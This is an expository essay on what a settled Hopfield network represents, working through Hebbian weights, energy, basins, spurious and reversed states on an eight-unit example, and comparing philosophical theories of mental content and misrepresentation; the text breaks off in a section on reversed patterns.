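# What a settled Hopfield network represents: memory retrieval, spurious states and self-representation

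## How a Hopfield network settles from a cue

A Hopfield network is a mathematical model of memory, built from many simple units that can each take one of two values and that all influence one another. Its designer stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between units. When the network starts from an incomplete or damaged version of one of those patterns, the units change one at a time until none changes any further. The final state might stand for the stored pattern, for the damaged version that started it, or for itself. People who work on these networks tend to address this question only in passing. The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wrote that the starting point "represents a partial knowledge" of a stored item, from which the system generates the rest. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues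 (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, liken the starting state to a question and the final state to something that can be read out and converted into the answer. The process that leads from one state to the other can be described simply, without reference to meaning.

Parts of the Hopfield model predate Hopfield's work. Amari (1972), in *Learning Patterns and Pattern Sequences by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements*, studied nets that "remember" some of the patterns they learn as stable equilibrium states. Little (1974), in *The Existence of Persistent States in the Brain*, gave each neuron the value +1 if it had just fired and −1 if it had not, updated all the neurons in step, and used the mathematics of magnets to work out when a pattern of firing could persist. According to Hertz, Krogh and Palmer's textbook on neural computation, Hopfield's contribution was to bring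 these pieces together, add an energy function, and stress that memories are states toward which the network moves. His reference list includes Little's paper and two later papers by Amari, but not Amari's 1972 paper. In an interview with JST, Japan's science and technology agency, Amari said that the work for which Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics had rediscovered Japanese ideas and advanced them. But in a comment published by the research institute RIKEN (2024), he credited Hopfield with proposing associative memory in neural networks and drawing many theoretical physicists into the field. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) cites both Amari and Little among the earlier work.

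### Units, weights and updates

Number the units from 1 to $N$ and write $S_i$ for the value of unit $i$, which is always +1 or −1. The state of the network is the list of all $N$ values and nothing more. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, for a neuron that fires or stays silent. The ±1 convention of Hertz and colleagues makes the arithmetic shorter.) A network of eight units has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, few enough to check by hand. Suppose that it stores these three:

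```
unit   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
A      +  +  +  +  -  -  -  -
B      +  +  -  -  +  +  -  -
C      +  -  +  -  +  -  +  -
```

Any two of these patterns agree at four units and disagree at the other four. The products of their values at each unit therefore sum to zero, which means the patterns are orthogonal.

Storing a pattern means adjusting the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit influences another. Write $\xi_i^\mu$ for the value of unit $i$ in stored pattern $\mu$, and $p$ for the number of stored patterns. The weight between units $i$ and $j$ is then

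$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \quad (i \neq j), \qquad w_{ii} = 0.$$

Each pattern adds $1/N$ to the weight between two units if they have the same value in it and subtracts $1/N$ if they differ. The rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. As Hertz and colleagues point out, the rule also strengthens a connection when both units are silent, which is probably not how synapses behave.

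In the eight-unit network, units 1 and 2 agree in A and B and differ in C, so their weight is (1 + 1 − 1)/8 = 1/8. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three patterns, so their weight is −3/8. Every other weight is 1/8, −1/8 or −3/8. Each weight is a sum over all three patterns, so no single weight belongs to A, B or C. While the network is in some other state, it contains no separate copy of A.

Once the weights are in place they stay fixed, and only the units change. To update unit $i$, add up the values of the other units, each multiplied by its weight. The total is the unit's input:

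$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} S_j.$$

A unit becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the input is zero, the unit keeps its current value, a convention Wiskott (2022) adopts in *Hopfield Networks* to stop units from switching back and forth forever. The network updates one unit at a time, usually in random order. It is in a settled state, or fixed point, when no unit would change its value if updated. Modern Hopfield networks replace the choice of sign with a softmax, which gives a weighted average over the stored patterns.

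Banning self-connections changes which states are settled, because a positive self-connection pushes a unit to keep its current value. For example, the state `+++--+--` matches none of the three patterns. With self-connections, units 3 to 6 would each receive an input of exactly zero and keep their values, so the network would stay in that state. Without them, each of those four units receives an input of size 3/8 opposing its current value, so the network leaves the state.

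### From a damaged copy back to A

It helps to have a measure of how close a state is to a stored pattern. The overlap with pattern $\mu$ is

$$m_\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \xi_i^\mu S_i,$$

which is 1 when the state and the pattern are identical, 0 when they agree at exactly half the units, and −1 when every unit is reversed. With the weights above, the input to a unit depends on the state only through these overlaps and the unit's own value:

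$$h_i = \sum_\mu m_\mu \xi_i^\mu - \frac{p}{N} S_i.$$

The last term is there only because the self-connections are missing.

When the network is in state A, its overlap with A is 1, and its overlaps with B and C are 0 because the patterns are orthogonal. The input to each unit is therefore $A_i - \tfrac{3}{8}A_i = \tfrac{5}{8}A_i$, which has the same sign as the unit's current value. No unit changes, so A is a settled state, and the same is true of B and C. If the patterns were not orthogonal, the other stored patterns would add a term to this input, usually called crosstalk, and A would be a settled state only if the crosstalk did not reverse the sign of any unit's input.

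Flip unit 8 from −1 to +1. The result, `++++---+`, is the cue: the state in which the network starts. Its overlap with A is 3/4, and its overlaps with B and C are both −1/4. Here are the inputs to all eight units, before and after the damage:

| Unit | Value in A | Input in state A | Value in the cue | Input in the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +5/8 | + | −1/8 |
| 2 | + | +5/8 | + | +3/8 |
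| 3 | + | +5/8 | + | +3/8 |
| 4 | + | +5/8 | + | +7/8 |
| 5 | − | −5/8 | − | −7/8 |
| 6 | − | −5/8 | − | −3/8 |
| 7 | − | −5/8 | − | −3/8 |
| 8 | − | −5/8 | + | −5/8 |

If unit 8 is updated first, its input is −5/8, the same as in the undamaged pattern, because the other seven units are correct and unit 8 has no connection to itself. This negative input sets unit 8 to −1, which returns the network to A. Every unit's value now agrees with its input again, so the network stays in A, and recall has succeeded in one step.

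The phrase "update unit 8 first" is doing some work, however. The table has another row where input and value disagree: unit 1 holds +1 but has an input of −1/8. The strong negative weight between units 1 and 8 is to blame, since the error at unit 8 now counts against the correct value at unit 1. If unit 1 comes up before unit 8, it flips to −1 and the network lands in `-+++---+`. At that point unit 8 has an input of +1/8, which agrees with its wrong value, and all the other units are content with theirs in the same purely arithmetical sense. The network has settled, two units away from A. Updating the remaining units changes nothing in either case, so under random updating the outcome depends on which of units 1 and 8 happens to come up first, and each result has a probability of one half. (Keeping the self-connections would have removed this particular fork, as it happens, and A would return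 in any order. Their drawback shows up elsewhere.)

### Energy, and why the network has to stop

Nothing said so far rules out a network that keeps changing forever. What rules it out is a quantity that Hopfield introduced by analogy with magnets, the energy:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} S_i S_j.$$

A pair of units lowers the energy when their values are equal and the weight between them is positive, or when their values are opposite and the weight is negative. When an update flips unit $i$, only the energy terms that involve $i$ change. Their total goes from $-S_i h_i$ to $+S_i h_i$, where $S_i$ is the unit's old value and $h_i$ is its input. The unit flipped because $h_i$ and $S_i$ had opposite signs, so the energy changes by $2S_ih_i = -2|h_i|$, which is always negative. The network therefore can never return to a state it has left, and since there are only finitely many states,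 the flips must eventually stop. The network is then at a local minimum, where no change to a single unit would lower the energy further.

In the eight-unit network, the cue has energy −1.25 and A has energy −2.5. The drop of 1.25 is twice the 5/8 that unit 8 received as input. The other route, through unit 1, lowers the energy by only 0.25 and ends at −1.5. The usual picture of a ball rolling into a valley can therefore mislead, and Hertz and colleagues call it useful but sometimes dangerous. Unlike a ball, which takes the steepest way down, the update rule takes whichever downhill step comes up first, even when that step is small and leads to a shallower minimum.

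Written in terms of overlaps, the energy is

$$E = \frac{p}{2} - \frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2,$$

so it is low when the state strongly resembles stored patterns. Hertz and colleagues show that one can run the argument in this direction and derive the Hebbian weights: start by asking for an energy that falls as the overlap with each pattern grows, multiply out the squares, and the weights appear as the coefficients. The squares have a side effect. An overlap of −1 lowers the energy as much as an overlap of +1, so whenever A is a settled state its complete reversal, `----++++`, is one as well, at the same energy.

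The argument depends on symmetric weights, $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, which the Hebbian rule always produces. If the two weights between a pair of units differed, the energy would contain their average while each update used only one of them, so a flip could raise the energy. Wiskott gives a two-unit example with $w_{12} = -1$ and $w_{21} = +1$, where updating unit 1 makes it the opposite of unit 2, and updating unit 2 makes it the same as unit 1. Updated in turn, the pair cycles through all four of its states forever. The argument also requires units to update one at a time. If two units with a symmetric weight of −1 both start at +1 and update simultaneously, they keep flipping together between −1 and +1.

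Real neurons do not have symmetric connections. Hertz and colleagues quote the physicist Gérard Toulouse, who called Hopfield's assumption of symmetry a "clever step backwards from biological realism". Symmetry guarantees that the network settles, but networks can settle without it. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random weights that were not symmetric, and the most common outcome was still a stable state. Occasionally the network entered a simple cycle or wandered within a small region near one state.

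### Basins of attraction

An attractor is a settled state to which nearby states move, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network reaches it. The network can recall a pattern from a damaged cue if the cue is still in that pattern's basin. Hopfield tested this in a network of 30 units with five random patterns. When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern at five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. When it differed at twelve units, the network did so about 20 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. The basins were also very unequal. From random starting states, the network reached some of the stored patterns and their reversals up to twenty times as often as others.

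Because the order of updates is random, a cue at the edge of a basin can settle into different attractors. The cue `++++---+` is one step from A and one step from another minimum. That minimum is a spurious state, an attractor that is not one of the stored patterns. It is also a mixture state, which here overlaps equally with A and the reversals of B and C. Of the eight-unit network's 256 states, fourteen are settled: the three stored patterns, their three reversals, and eight mixtures of this kind.

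The high proportion of unwanted states is partly due to the small size of the example. Results on how many patterns a Hopfield network can hold assume many units and randomly drawn patterns, whereas this example has eight units and three patterns chosen by hand to be orthogonal. It is useful for following each step of a recall exactly, but it is a poor guide to how often recall succeeds in a large network. The same eight units can also show why stability alone is a weak test of memory. If they store eight mutually orthogonal patterns, the contributions to every weight cancel to zero. The eight patterns are then stable, but so are the other 248 states, so the network stays in whatever state it starts in.

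## What would make a settled state represent one thing rather than another

A state can be stable without being about anything. Suppose someone uses the eight-unit network to recognise three people, so that A, B and C encode photographs of Anna, Boris and Carla. As before, the network starts from the damaged cue `++++---+` and settles in A, `++++----`. Philosophers call the physical state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Egan (2014) explains that the two need separate names because the vehicle has causal powers and produces behaviour, while the content is a matter of meaning. Here the vehicle is clearly the eight units with their present values, but there are three serious candidates for its content.

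### The stored pattern, the cue, or the state itself

On the first reading, the settled state represents the stored pattern. That leaves a choice open, because a stored pattern is itself a state of the network. The content could be that earlier state, the one the units were in when the learning rule set the weights. Or it could be Anna, the item in the world that produced the pattern. The two come apart as soon as something goes wrong during storage. If a scratched lens had flipped unit 3, a perfect recall would match the earlier state exactly and Anna only roughly. The past-state version also has a difficulty of its own: a programmer can calculate the weights from a list of patterns without ever putting the network into any of them, and then there is no past state to represent. (Causal theories of remembering, which require a chain of causes from the original experience to the memory, do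 not need one, provided that the list came from Anna's photograph.)

On the second reading, the settled state represents the cue, which is either the state `++++---+` in which this run began or the damaged photograph that someone fed in to produce that state. The settled state would then be something like a percept, an interpretation of the current input that differs from it at unit 8.

The third reading is that the state represents itself. On this reading, the present occurrence of `++++----` has that same occurrence as its content, much as some theories of consciousness hold that a conscious state represents itself. This requires more than being identical to itself, since a stone is identical to itself and represents nothing. The third reading is easy to confuse with the past-state version of the first, because the eight values are the same in both, but in the past-state version the content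 is the state's occurrence at the moment of storage rather than its present one.

The readings can be compatible. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions a firefly's signal that mates and predators use for different information. A theory of content has to explain what would make one reading true and another false, and six kinds of rule are available for this.

### Covariation

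The crudest rule is the causal one, that a state represents whatever can trigger it. Cash's *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations* shows what is wrong with this rule through an imaginary learner, Diedre, who has a mental state that kangaroos trigger. One day a wallaby triggers it too. Diedre seems to have made a mistake, but under the causal rule the state's content is "kangaroo or wallaby", so she is right. The rule rules out error, because anything that can trigger the state counts as part of its content. This is the disjunction problem, and it is severe for a Hopfield network, since any cue in A's basin of attraction can make the network settle in A, whoever's photograph the cue came from.

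Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state $R$ carries the information that $S$ only if, given certain background conditions, $P(S \mid R) = 1$. Such certainty hardly ever occurs in nature, and where it does, the state cannot be wrong. Dretske therefore set aside a learning period. Whatever triggers the state during training fixes its content, and later triggers of other kinds count as errors. This proposal suits a Hopfield network unusually well, because the network has a separate storage phase after which its weights stay fixed. The standard reply, from Jerry Fodor, is that a wallaby would also have triggered the state if one had turned up during Diedre's training, so the training never tied the state to kangaroos alone. Likewise, if Anna's twin had sat for the photograph, the learning rule would have written the same A. Cash answers that the content is a description, only as specific as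 the training. If Diedre's lessons included just kangaroos and walruses, her state means something like "a beast that gets around by hopping on its back legs".

The psychologist Marius Usher gave covariation a statistical form that does not need certainty. According to Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on the day. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the rule as two inequalities. State $R_i$ represents item $S_i$ if, for every other item $S_j$ and every other state $R_j$,

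$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j).$$

The first inequality holds when no other item triggers the state as reliably as $S_i$ does, and the second holds when no other state is as good a sign of $S_i$. One can test both by starting the network many times from damaged copies of each pattern and counting how often it settles into each state.

The counts can tie, even in the small example. If each cue is a copy of A, B or C with one randomly chosen unit flipped, a copy of A settles in A half the time and in some mixture state the other half. Damaged copies of B and C never settle in one of those mixtures, `-+++---+`, so settling there is as certain a sign that the cue came from A as settling in A itself. The second inequality becomes an equality, and the rule, taken literally, gives neither state Anna as its content. Artiga and Sebastián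 object more generally that theories of this kind don't allow two states to have the same content.

They also object that the rule cannot handle frequent error. The drone fly is harmless but looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and drone flies each trigger a predator's warning state six times in ten, and that 60 per cent of the insects are drone flies. Then 60 per cent of the warnings are false, and the first inequality fails because bees are no better at triggering the state than their mimics. Yet the predator's refusal to eat a harmless fly makes sense only if the state means "bee" or something similar. Usher anticipated part of this objection in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), which discusses a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. The rule handles that case because danger still triggers the alarm more reliably than anything else does, but it fails when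 a perfect mimic triggers the state just as reliably.

The more pressing difficulty for the three readings is that, as Shea notes, a neural state usually correlates most strongly with its immediate causes and effects, not with the distant things it seems to be about. In a Hopfield network with a fixed update order, state A correlates perfectly with the cue having been in A's basin, but less than perfectly with Anna. A rule that selects whatever correlates most strongly with the state will therefore tend to favor the cue just because it is closer in the causal chain, in any network and for any task.

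### Function

One response is to ask what a state is for. Dretske himself adopted this approach in 1986, when he proposed that a state can mean that something is so only if it has the function of indicating that thing's condition (quoted in Cummins, *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, 1996). A state that fails in its function can still represent something, but wrongly, just as a heart that fails to pump is still a heart.

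Theories differ over where to look for the function. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, looks to the consumer, the part of a system (or the user) that reads a state and acts on it. Evolution or learning has shaped the consumer to read states by a definite rule. When a returning honeybee dances to direct others to nectar, for example, turning the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to a 20-degree change in the nectar's direction, and the watching bees fly accordingly. The content of a dance is what would have to be true, under that rule, for the watchers to succeed in the normal way. Karen Neander puts more weight on the producer, and asks what evolution selected the mechanism to respond to. On either version, finding out what a settled state represents requires first finding out what reads it or what produced it, and how that mechanism came to be there.

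Shea drops the requirement of a single consumer, because real brains contain loops and branches in which no single part reads the representation. He starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system brings about robustly across varied circumstances and that help explain why the system still exists and still behaves that way. The explanation can involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or the survival of the individual organism. His toy example is a device that moves along a line until it reaches a point T. If a power source at T recharges the device, reaching T becomes its function. A state inside the device then represents whichever of its correlates most directly explains how the device reaches T.

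This gives us a test that bears on the three readings. We hold the inner workings fixed, strengthen one correlation at a time, and see which change most directly improves performance. If the task is to find the person in a damaged photograph, we would ask whether performance improves more when settled states correlate more strongly with the right person or with the exact condition of the photograph. The answer could well differ for another task, such as keeping a record of what the camera delivered. Shea presents the test as evidence, not as a definition, and warns that it can give the wrong result.

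Function theories don't easily settle which content a function fixes. A frog's visual neurons respond to small dark moving things, most of which are flies. If the neurons represent "fly" rather than "dark moving dot" because flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, Usher asks why they don't represent "nutrient", since it was the nutrients that helped. He also cites an experiment in which cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex learned to respond to cats and then, after the task changed, responded to animals with long legs. If the cells' whole history fixes their content, they probably still represent cats. Usher thinks that counting only the latest history implicitly lets present performance decide. The same problem arises if someone overwrites a network's weights so that `++++----` now comes from a different photograph.

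A more basic objection is that an engineered Hopfield network has no function except the one its user gives it. Nothing selected it and nothing recharges it. The eight-unit network's learning rule stores each pattern once, and later success or failure in recall doesn't change the weights, so it is not feedback learning. Shea grants that intentional design can supply a task function but mostly leaves such functions aside, because a theory of where meaning comes from cannot begin with a designer who already means something. That is a good reason to set them aside in a theory of minds, but not to deny that engineered states have content. A printed map gets its content entirely from the people who make and read it, and it can still show a river in the wrong place. The objection therefore changes whose content is at issue. If a network is an isolated program, its user is the consumer, and we have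 to look at how the user reads the output. If it is part of an animal, or of a robot that learns from its mistakes, the function may belong to the system itself.

### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, also philosophers, hold that content depends on the relations within a set of vehicles mirroring the relations within a set of objects, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A single state need not look like what it represents. Overlap between patterns is one such relation in a Hopfield network, so one can check whether patterns for similar faces overlap more than patterns for dissimilar ones.

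Resemblance of this kind is easy to find, however. In the eight-unit network, every pair of stored patterns has an overlap of zero. If Anna, Boris and Carla are all equally unlike one another, all six ways of matching the three patterns with the three people preserve the structure perfectly, so structure alone cannot determine that A represents Anna. Millikan makes a more general version of this objection to Cummins, who also holds that representations share structure with what they represent. With enough freedom in choosing the parts and relations to compare, any object can count as a picture of any other, and a data structure in a chess program can stand for any position on the board. Any object can also count as a picture of itself, which would make self-representation true of everything and therefore uninteresting. For Millikan, the reading rule that the consumer has acquired narrows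 the choice.

Shea adds a related requirement, that the system must exploit the correspondence. In the rat's hippocampus, the relations between cells that fire at different places matter because the rat uses them to work out routes. By the same test, the distances between a network's settled states matter only if something downstream depends on them. A program that only looks up each final state in a list of names doesn't use those distances, however closely they match the distances between faces.

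### What the state is being used to represent

Cummins thinks that most theories struggle with error because they use one relation to determine both what a representation's content is and what it is being used to represent. His example is a chess program that considers a series of moves and needs a representation of the resulting position, P2. It instead constructs a representation of a slightly different position, P3, in which the game is a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. P3 is the representation's content, and P2 is its target, which is what the program was using it to represent on that occasion. Error is a mismatch between content and target, so whatever fixes the target has to be independent of whatever fixes the content.

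A representation can be true and still be an error in this sense. Cummins imagines a student who has learned two true statements about how people recognise letters but has stored only one of them. An exam question calls for the other, but the student retrieves the stored one and gets the answer wrong. Whether a representation is an error also depends on its job. When a bell makes Pavlov's dog represent food, the representation is correct if its job is to represent what will come next, and an error if its job is to represent the current sound.

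A settled state can have different targets in the same way. If someone feeds in a torn photograph to find out who it shows, the target is the person. If someone uses the network to remove noise from images, the target is the undamaged original of that particular cue. If someone only wants to inspect what the learning rule stored, the target is a past state of the network. The run from `++++---+` to `++++----` is the same in all three cases. One can establish the target by asking what the result is for, before looking at the result.

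If targets are distinct from contents, they need an explanation too. Cummins explains them by the function of the mechanism that produces the representation, so the worry about engineered networks applies to targets too. Millikan also objects that Cummins separates content too sharply from use, because on his account a representation could be correct even if the system broke down as a result of trying to use it. But one can accept Millikan's theory of content and keep Cummins's distinction. A consumer's reading rule can fix what `++++----` means in general, while the task fixes what the state is supposed to be about on a particular occasion.

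### Error that the system can detect

All the rules so far let an outsider decide that a state is wrong. Mark Bickhard, another philosopher, argues that content must be defined within the system, in a way that lets the system discover its own mistakes. As Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) explain his view in *What does it mean to represent?*, a history of selection lies outside the system and cannot cause anything in it now. Only an observer who can already represent that history could use it to assign content, and then the observer's own representations would need explaining.

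Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya built a small simulated network to show how that might work. It has one unit for salt and one for sugar, which inhibit each other, and lower units for features and actions such as "white", "looking", "salty" and "tasting". The salt unit becomes active when "looking" and "white" are active together, or "tasting" and "salty", and it then sustains itself through a connection to itself. Each lower unit has two error units, one for a feature that is present when it should not be and one for an expected feature that is missing. Suppose the network looks at white grains, and the salt unit becomes active and suppresses the sugar unit. If the network then tastes the grains and "salty" stays inactive, the error unit for missing saltiness becomes active, and the total error inhibits the salt unit. By contrast, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that a feedforward network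 that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old makes no mistake from its own point of view, because it has only ever registered wrinkles, and the wrinkles are there.

The corresponding check in a Hopfield network is whether a signal differs between right and wrong outcomes and leads to revision. A settled state's energy could be such a signal if something in the system reads it.

Bickhard's argument against appealing to history is weaker than it looks. Shea describes his own theory as close in spirit to Dretske's view that past correlations are a structuring cause of behaviour, meaning that they explain why a system has the wiring it has, even though they no longer act on it. Bickhard's positive proposal also has a gap, because the error units detect only a clash between one set of signals and another. A substitute with white grains that tasted exactly like salt would produce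 no clash, so the salt unit would be wrong without any error signal. Appealing to further tests that could in principle expose the substitute would make the content depend on tests that the network cannot itself carry out. Detectable error is a good sign that a system treats its own states as answerable to something, but it is less convincing as a complete account of what they are answerable to.

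### Content as a gloss

Egan doubts that any of these relations fixes content once and for all. A device adds if we can map its physical states onto numbers so that, whenever two input states cause an output state, the output's number is the sum of the inputs' numbers. This description leaves out what the numbers count, such as eggs or euros. A theorist supplies that content, which Egan calls a gloss, to explain how adding helps in a particular setting.

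A Hopfield network's equivalent of adding is the function from starting states to settled states. "It recognised Anna" and "it restored the image" are both glosses on that function. We choose between them by asking which capacity needs explaining and which description explains it. Whether the network has made an error therefore depends partly on who is doing the explaining, as Egan would accept. But the vehicles and the function they compute are real, and they limit which glosses are useful. For example, a gloss on which `++++----` stood for the weather in Lima would not explain anything the network does.

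### When a wrong result is a misrepresentation

Retrieval failure is the simpler notion. The process should have delivered one pattern, and the network settled in another state or did not settle at all. To establish this, one compares two lists of values, and no theory of content is needed. Misrepresentation requires three further things:

1. The settled state has a content, under a rule that does not depend on how this particular run turned out.
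2. The run has a target, and something other than the state's content fixes it.
3. The content does not fit the target.

If the first condition fails, something has gone wrong, but the state has no content that could be mistaken. If only the second fails, the state has content but nothing to be wrong about. So anyone who claims that an unwanted settled state misrepresents must supply a rule that gives content to states nobody stored as well as to stored ones.

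Restoring a stored pattern exactly is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the content right. If the programmer filed Boris's photograph under Anna's name, the network can restore the stored pattern perfectly and the user will still get the wrong face. A settled state may also differ from A only at one unit that the program reading it ignores. The network has then failed to restore the exact pattern, but the content may be entirely right.

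Misrepresentation should also explain something that plain failure does not. In Shea's example, a man misjudges the time by fifteen minutes and reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. The content of his error explains the particular way he fails. Similarly, failed retrieval explains why a user did not telephone Anna, but only a state with the wrong content explains why the user telephoned Boris.

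*More about Error*, a later chapter of Cummins's book, distinguishes forced from unforced errors. An error is forced if the system had no correct representation available, and unforced if it had one but selected another. If a network is queried about a person whose photograph it never stored, any answer may be a forced error. The chapter also treats accuracy as a matter of degree and separates the size of an error from its seriousness, since a tiny error about a mushroom can kill. Overlap with the stored pattern is therefore at best a rough guide to accuracy, and it does not show how much the difference matters to whoever uses the result.

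| Rule | What fixes the content | What to check in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | The item that the state tracks better than any other | How often each item leads to each settled state, counted in both directions |
| Function | What selection, learning or use has given the state the job of indicating | What reads the state, and which correlation makes the task succeed |
| Structural resemblance | A match between relations among states and relations among items | Whether anything downstream depends on the distances between settled states |
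| Content separate from target | A theory of content, with the purpose of the run fixing only the target | What the result is for, established before looking at the result |
| Detectable error | Expectations within the system that later signals can contradict | Whether a signal marks wrong outcomes and leads to revision |
| Explanatory gloss | The description that best explains the capacity in question | Which capacity needs explaining, and for whom |

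## Recall of a stored pattern from a damaged cue

When recall succeeds, the network starts in a damaged copy of the stored pattern A and settles into a state that matches A at all eight units, including those where the cue was wrong. This match alone doesn't show what the state represents, since one thing can match another without being about it. A more informative test is to change the cue and the stored patterns separately and see which change the settled state follows.

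### Changing the cue, then changing the memories

Suppose the eight units always update in order from unit 8 down to unit 1, so that the outcome doesn't depend on chance. In the first four runs below, the network stores A, B and C as before, and the cue is a copy of A with one error, at unit 8, 7, 6 or 5. Before the fifth run, the programmer replaces A with D, the pattern for a fourth person, Dora. Like A, D is orthogonal to B and C.

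```
run   stored     cue         settled state
1     A, B, C    ++++---+    ++++----   (A)
2     A, B, C    ++++--+-    ++++----   (A)
3     A, B, C    ++++-+--    ++++----   (A)
4     A, B, C    +++++---    ++++----   (A)
5     D, B, C    ++++---+    +++----+   (D)
```

The first four cues lie in the same basin, so they all give the same result. With this update order, an error at any of units 1 to 4 would put the cue outside that basin. Runs 1 and 5 use the same cue, which is one unit away from both A and D. Only the weights differ between these runs, and the result changes from Anna's pattern to Dora's.

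These two interventions count against the view that the settled state represents the cue. If the state's content is the exact cue, then the state is wrong about unit 8 in run 1, and in general recall becomes less accurate the more damage it repairs. If the content is coarser, such as "the cue lay in A's basin", then the state can never be wrong, because with a fixed update order the network settles in A only when the cue lay in A's basin.

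The stored-pattern reading has neither problem, and it fits what people want from such a memory. Hopfield's example is a stored reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Entering only "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the complete reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". A user would take the output as the stored reference, not as a report of what they typed. The technical literature mostly takes this reading for granted. According to *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025), for instance, stable fixed points represent stored patterns, either alone or together with their basins.

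The interventions don't show whether the content is Anna or the earlier network state that encoded her photograph, because replacing A with D changes both. They also don't test whether the state represents itself, because any change to the state would also change the thing it would be representing.

### What the settled state keeps of the cue

The settled state still shows which basin the cue lay in. After runs 1 to 4, an observer who sees A can rule out every starting state that leads elsewhere, but can't tell which unit was wrong. The network can't recover this either, because it held the cue only in the states of its units, and recall has overwritten them.

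How much we can infer about the cue from the settled state depends on the size of the basin. In a simulation in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026), a network of 400 units that stored 18 random patterns corrected a cue with 112 wrong units, raising its overlap with the stored pattern from 0.44 to 1. If an attractor can be reached from cues this damaged, we can infer little about the cue except that it lay in the basin. Dehghani points out that a basin's size depends on the update rule and on correlations with other patterns, as well as on the pattern itself. Storing one more face could therefore change what we can infer from A about its cue, even though A would still stand for Anna.

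In older memory models, the output preserved much more of the cue. In a linear associative network, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no thresholds. Hopfield considers such a network that has learned to produce $O_1$ from stimulus $S_1$ and $O_2$ from $S_2$. Given the mixed stimulus $0.6S_1 + 0.4S_2$, it returns $0.6O_1 + 0.4O_2$, which he calls "generally meaningless". His own network would, with high probability, return $O_1$.

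The eight-unit patterns show where the difference comes from. Here is a blend of A and B in those proportions:

$$0.6A + 0.4B = (1,\ 1,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ -0.2,\ -1,\ -1).$$

If we multiply this list by the weights, every number shrinks to five eighths of its size. A linear network would output these smaller numbers. If we instead keep only their signs, we get `++++----`, which is exactly A. Blends of 0.9 to 0.1 or 0.51 to 0.49 would also give A. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes the sign function as forcing a choice between patterns.

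The linear output is an excellent record of the cue, because anyone who knows A and B can read their proportions from it, but it does not identify who is in the photograph. The threshold discards those proportions, so the result can identify a stored pattern but is nearly useless for describing the input.

### A perfect copy of the wrong memory

Hopfield tested recall in a network of 30 units with five random memories. He made each starting state by randomly altering a known memory, then checked whether the network reached the memory closest to that state, which need not be the one he had altered. The network nearly always did so when the starting state differed from the closest memory in up to five units, and mostly failed when it differed in twelve. A state that differs in twelve units has an overlap of only 0.2 with the closest memory. That is hardly a resemblance, since about nine in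 ten randomly chosen states lie at least that close to one of the five memories or their reversals.

In run 3, the memory nearest to the cue may not be the one that was altered to produce it. The cue, `++++-+--`, differs from A at unit 6 and from B at units 3, 4 and 5. If the photograph was of Boris and damage at those three units produced the cue, the network still settles in A, so it recalls a stored pattern perfectly but for the wrong person.

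It is debatable whether the network has malfunctioned. Dehghani defines a memory error as motion into the wrong basin, and this looks like one. But UC San Diego's *Rate-based Recurrent Networks*, notes based on the textbook by Hertz and colleagues, defines the network's task as producing the stored pattern that most closely resembles the input. By that standard the network has worked correctly, because the cue resembles A more than B.

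It has also made the better guess. If damage flips each unit independently with probability $q$, the odds that this cue came from A rather than B, assuming that both are equally common, are

$$\frac{q(1-q)^7}{q^3(1-q)^5} = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2.$$

For $q = 0.1$ the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of Anna. If Boris's photograph came up a hundred times as often as Anna's, he would be slightly more likely to be the source. But the network would still settle in A, because it stores each pattern once and has no record of how often people look for each one.

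The purpose of the run fixes the target, and the target determines whether the result is correct. If the target is the stored pattern nearest to the cue, the result is correct. If the target is the person in the photograph, Boris, the state misrepresents him, because its content is Anna. A stood for Anna before the run began, so its content does not depend on how the run turned out. With this second target, the result is therefore a clear case of misrepresentation, and it involves no spurious state. In Cummins's terms the error looks unforced, because the network had stored a correct representation of Boris, although no rule based on resemblance alone could have selected it from this cue.

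Nothing in the network shows that the recall was wrong. The final state and its energy are the same as after a correct recall of A. The network changed only one unit to reach A, but would have had to change three to return to B, so someone who took a short path as a sign of reliable recall would trust this result more than the right answer.

### The reversed pattern

The reversal of A, `----++++`, is also an attractor. An exercise in *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, shows how a network can end up in such a state. A network of 25 units stores an image of the letter E and receives a cue with 20 wrong pixels. The overlap between the cue and the stored image is −0.6, so every unit moves toward the opposite of its stored value, and the network settles in an exact negative of the E.

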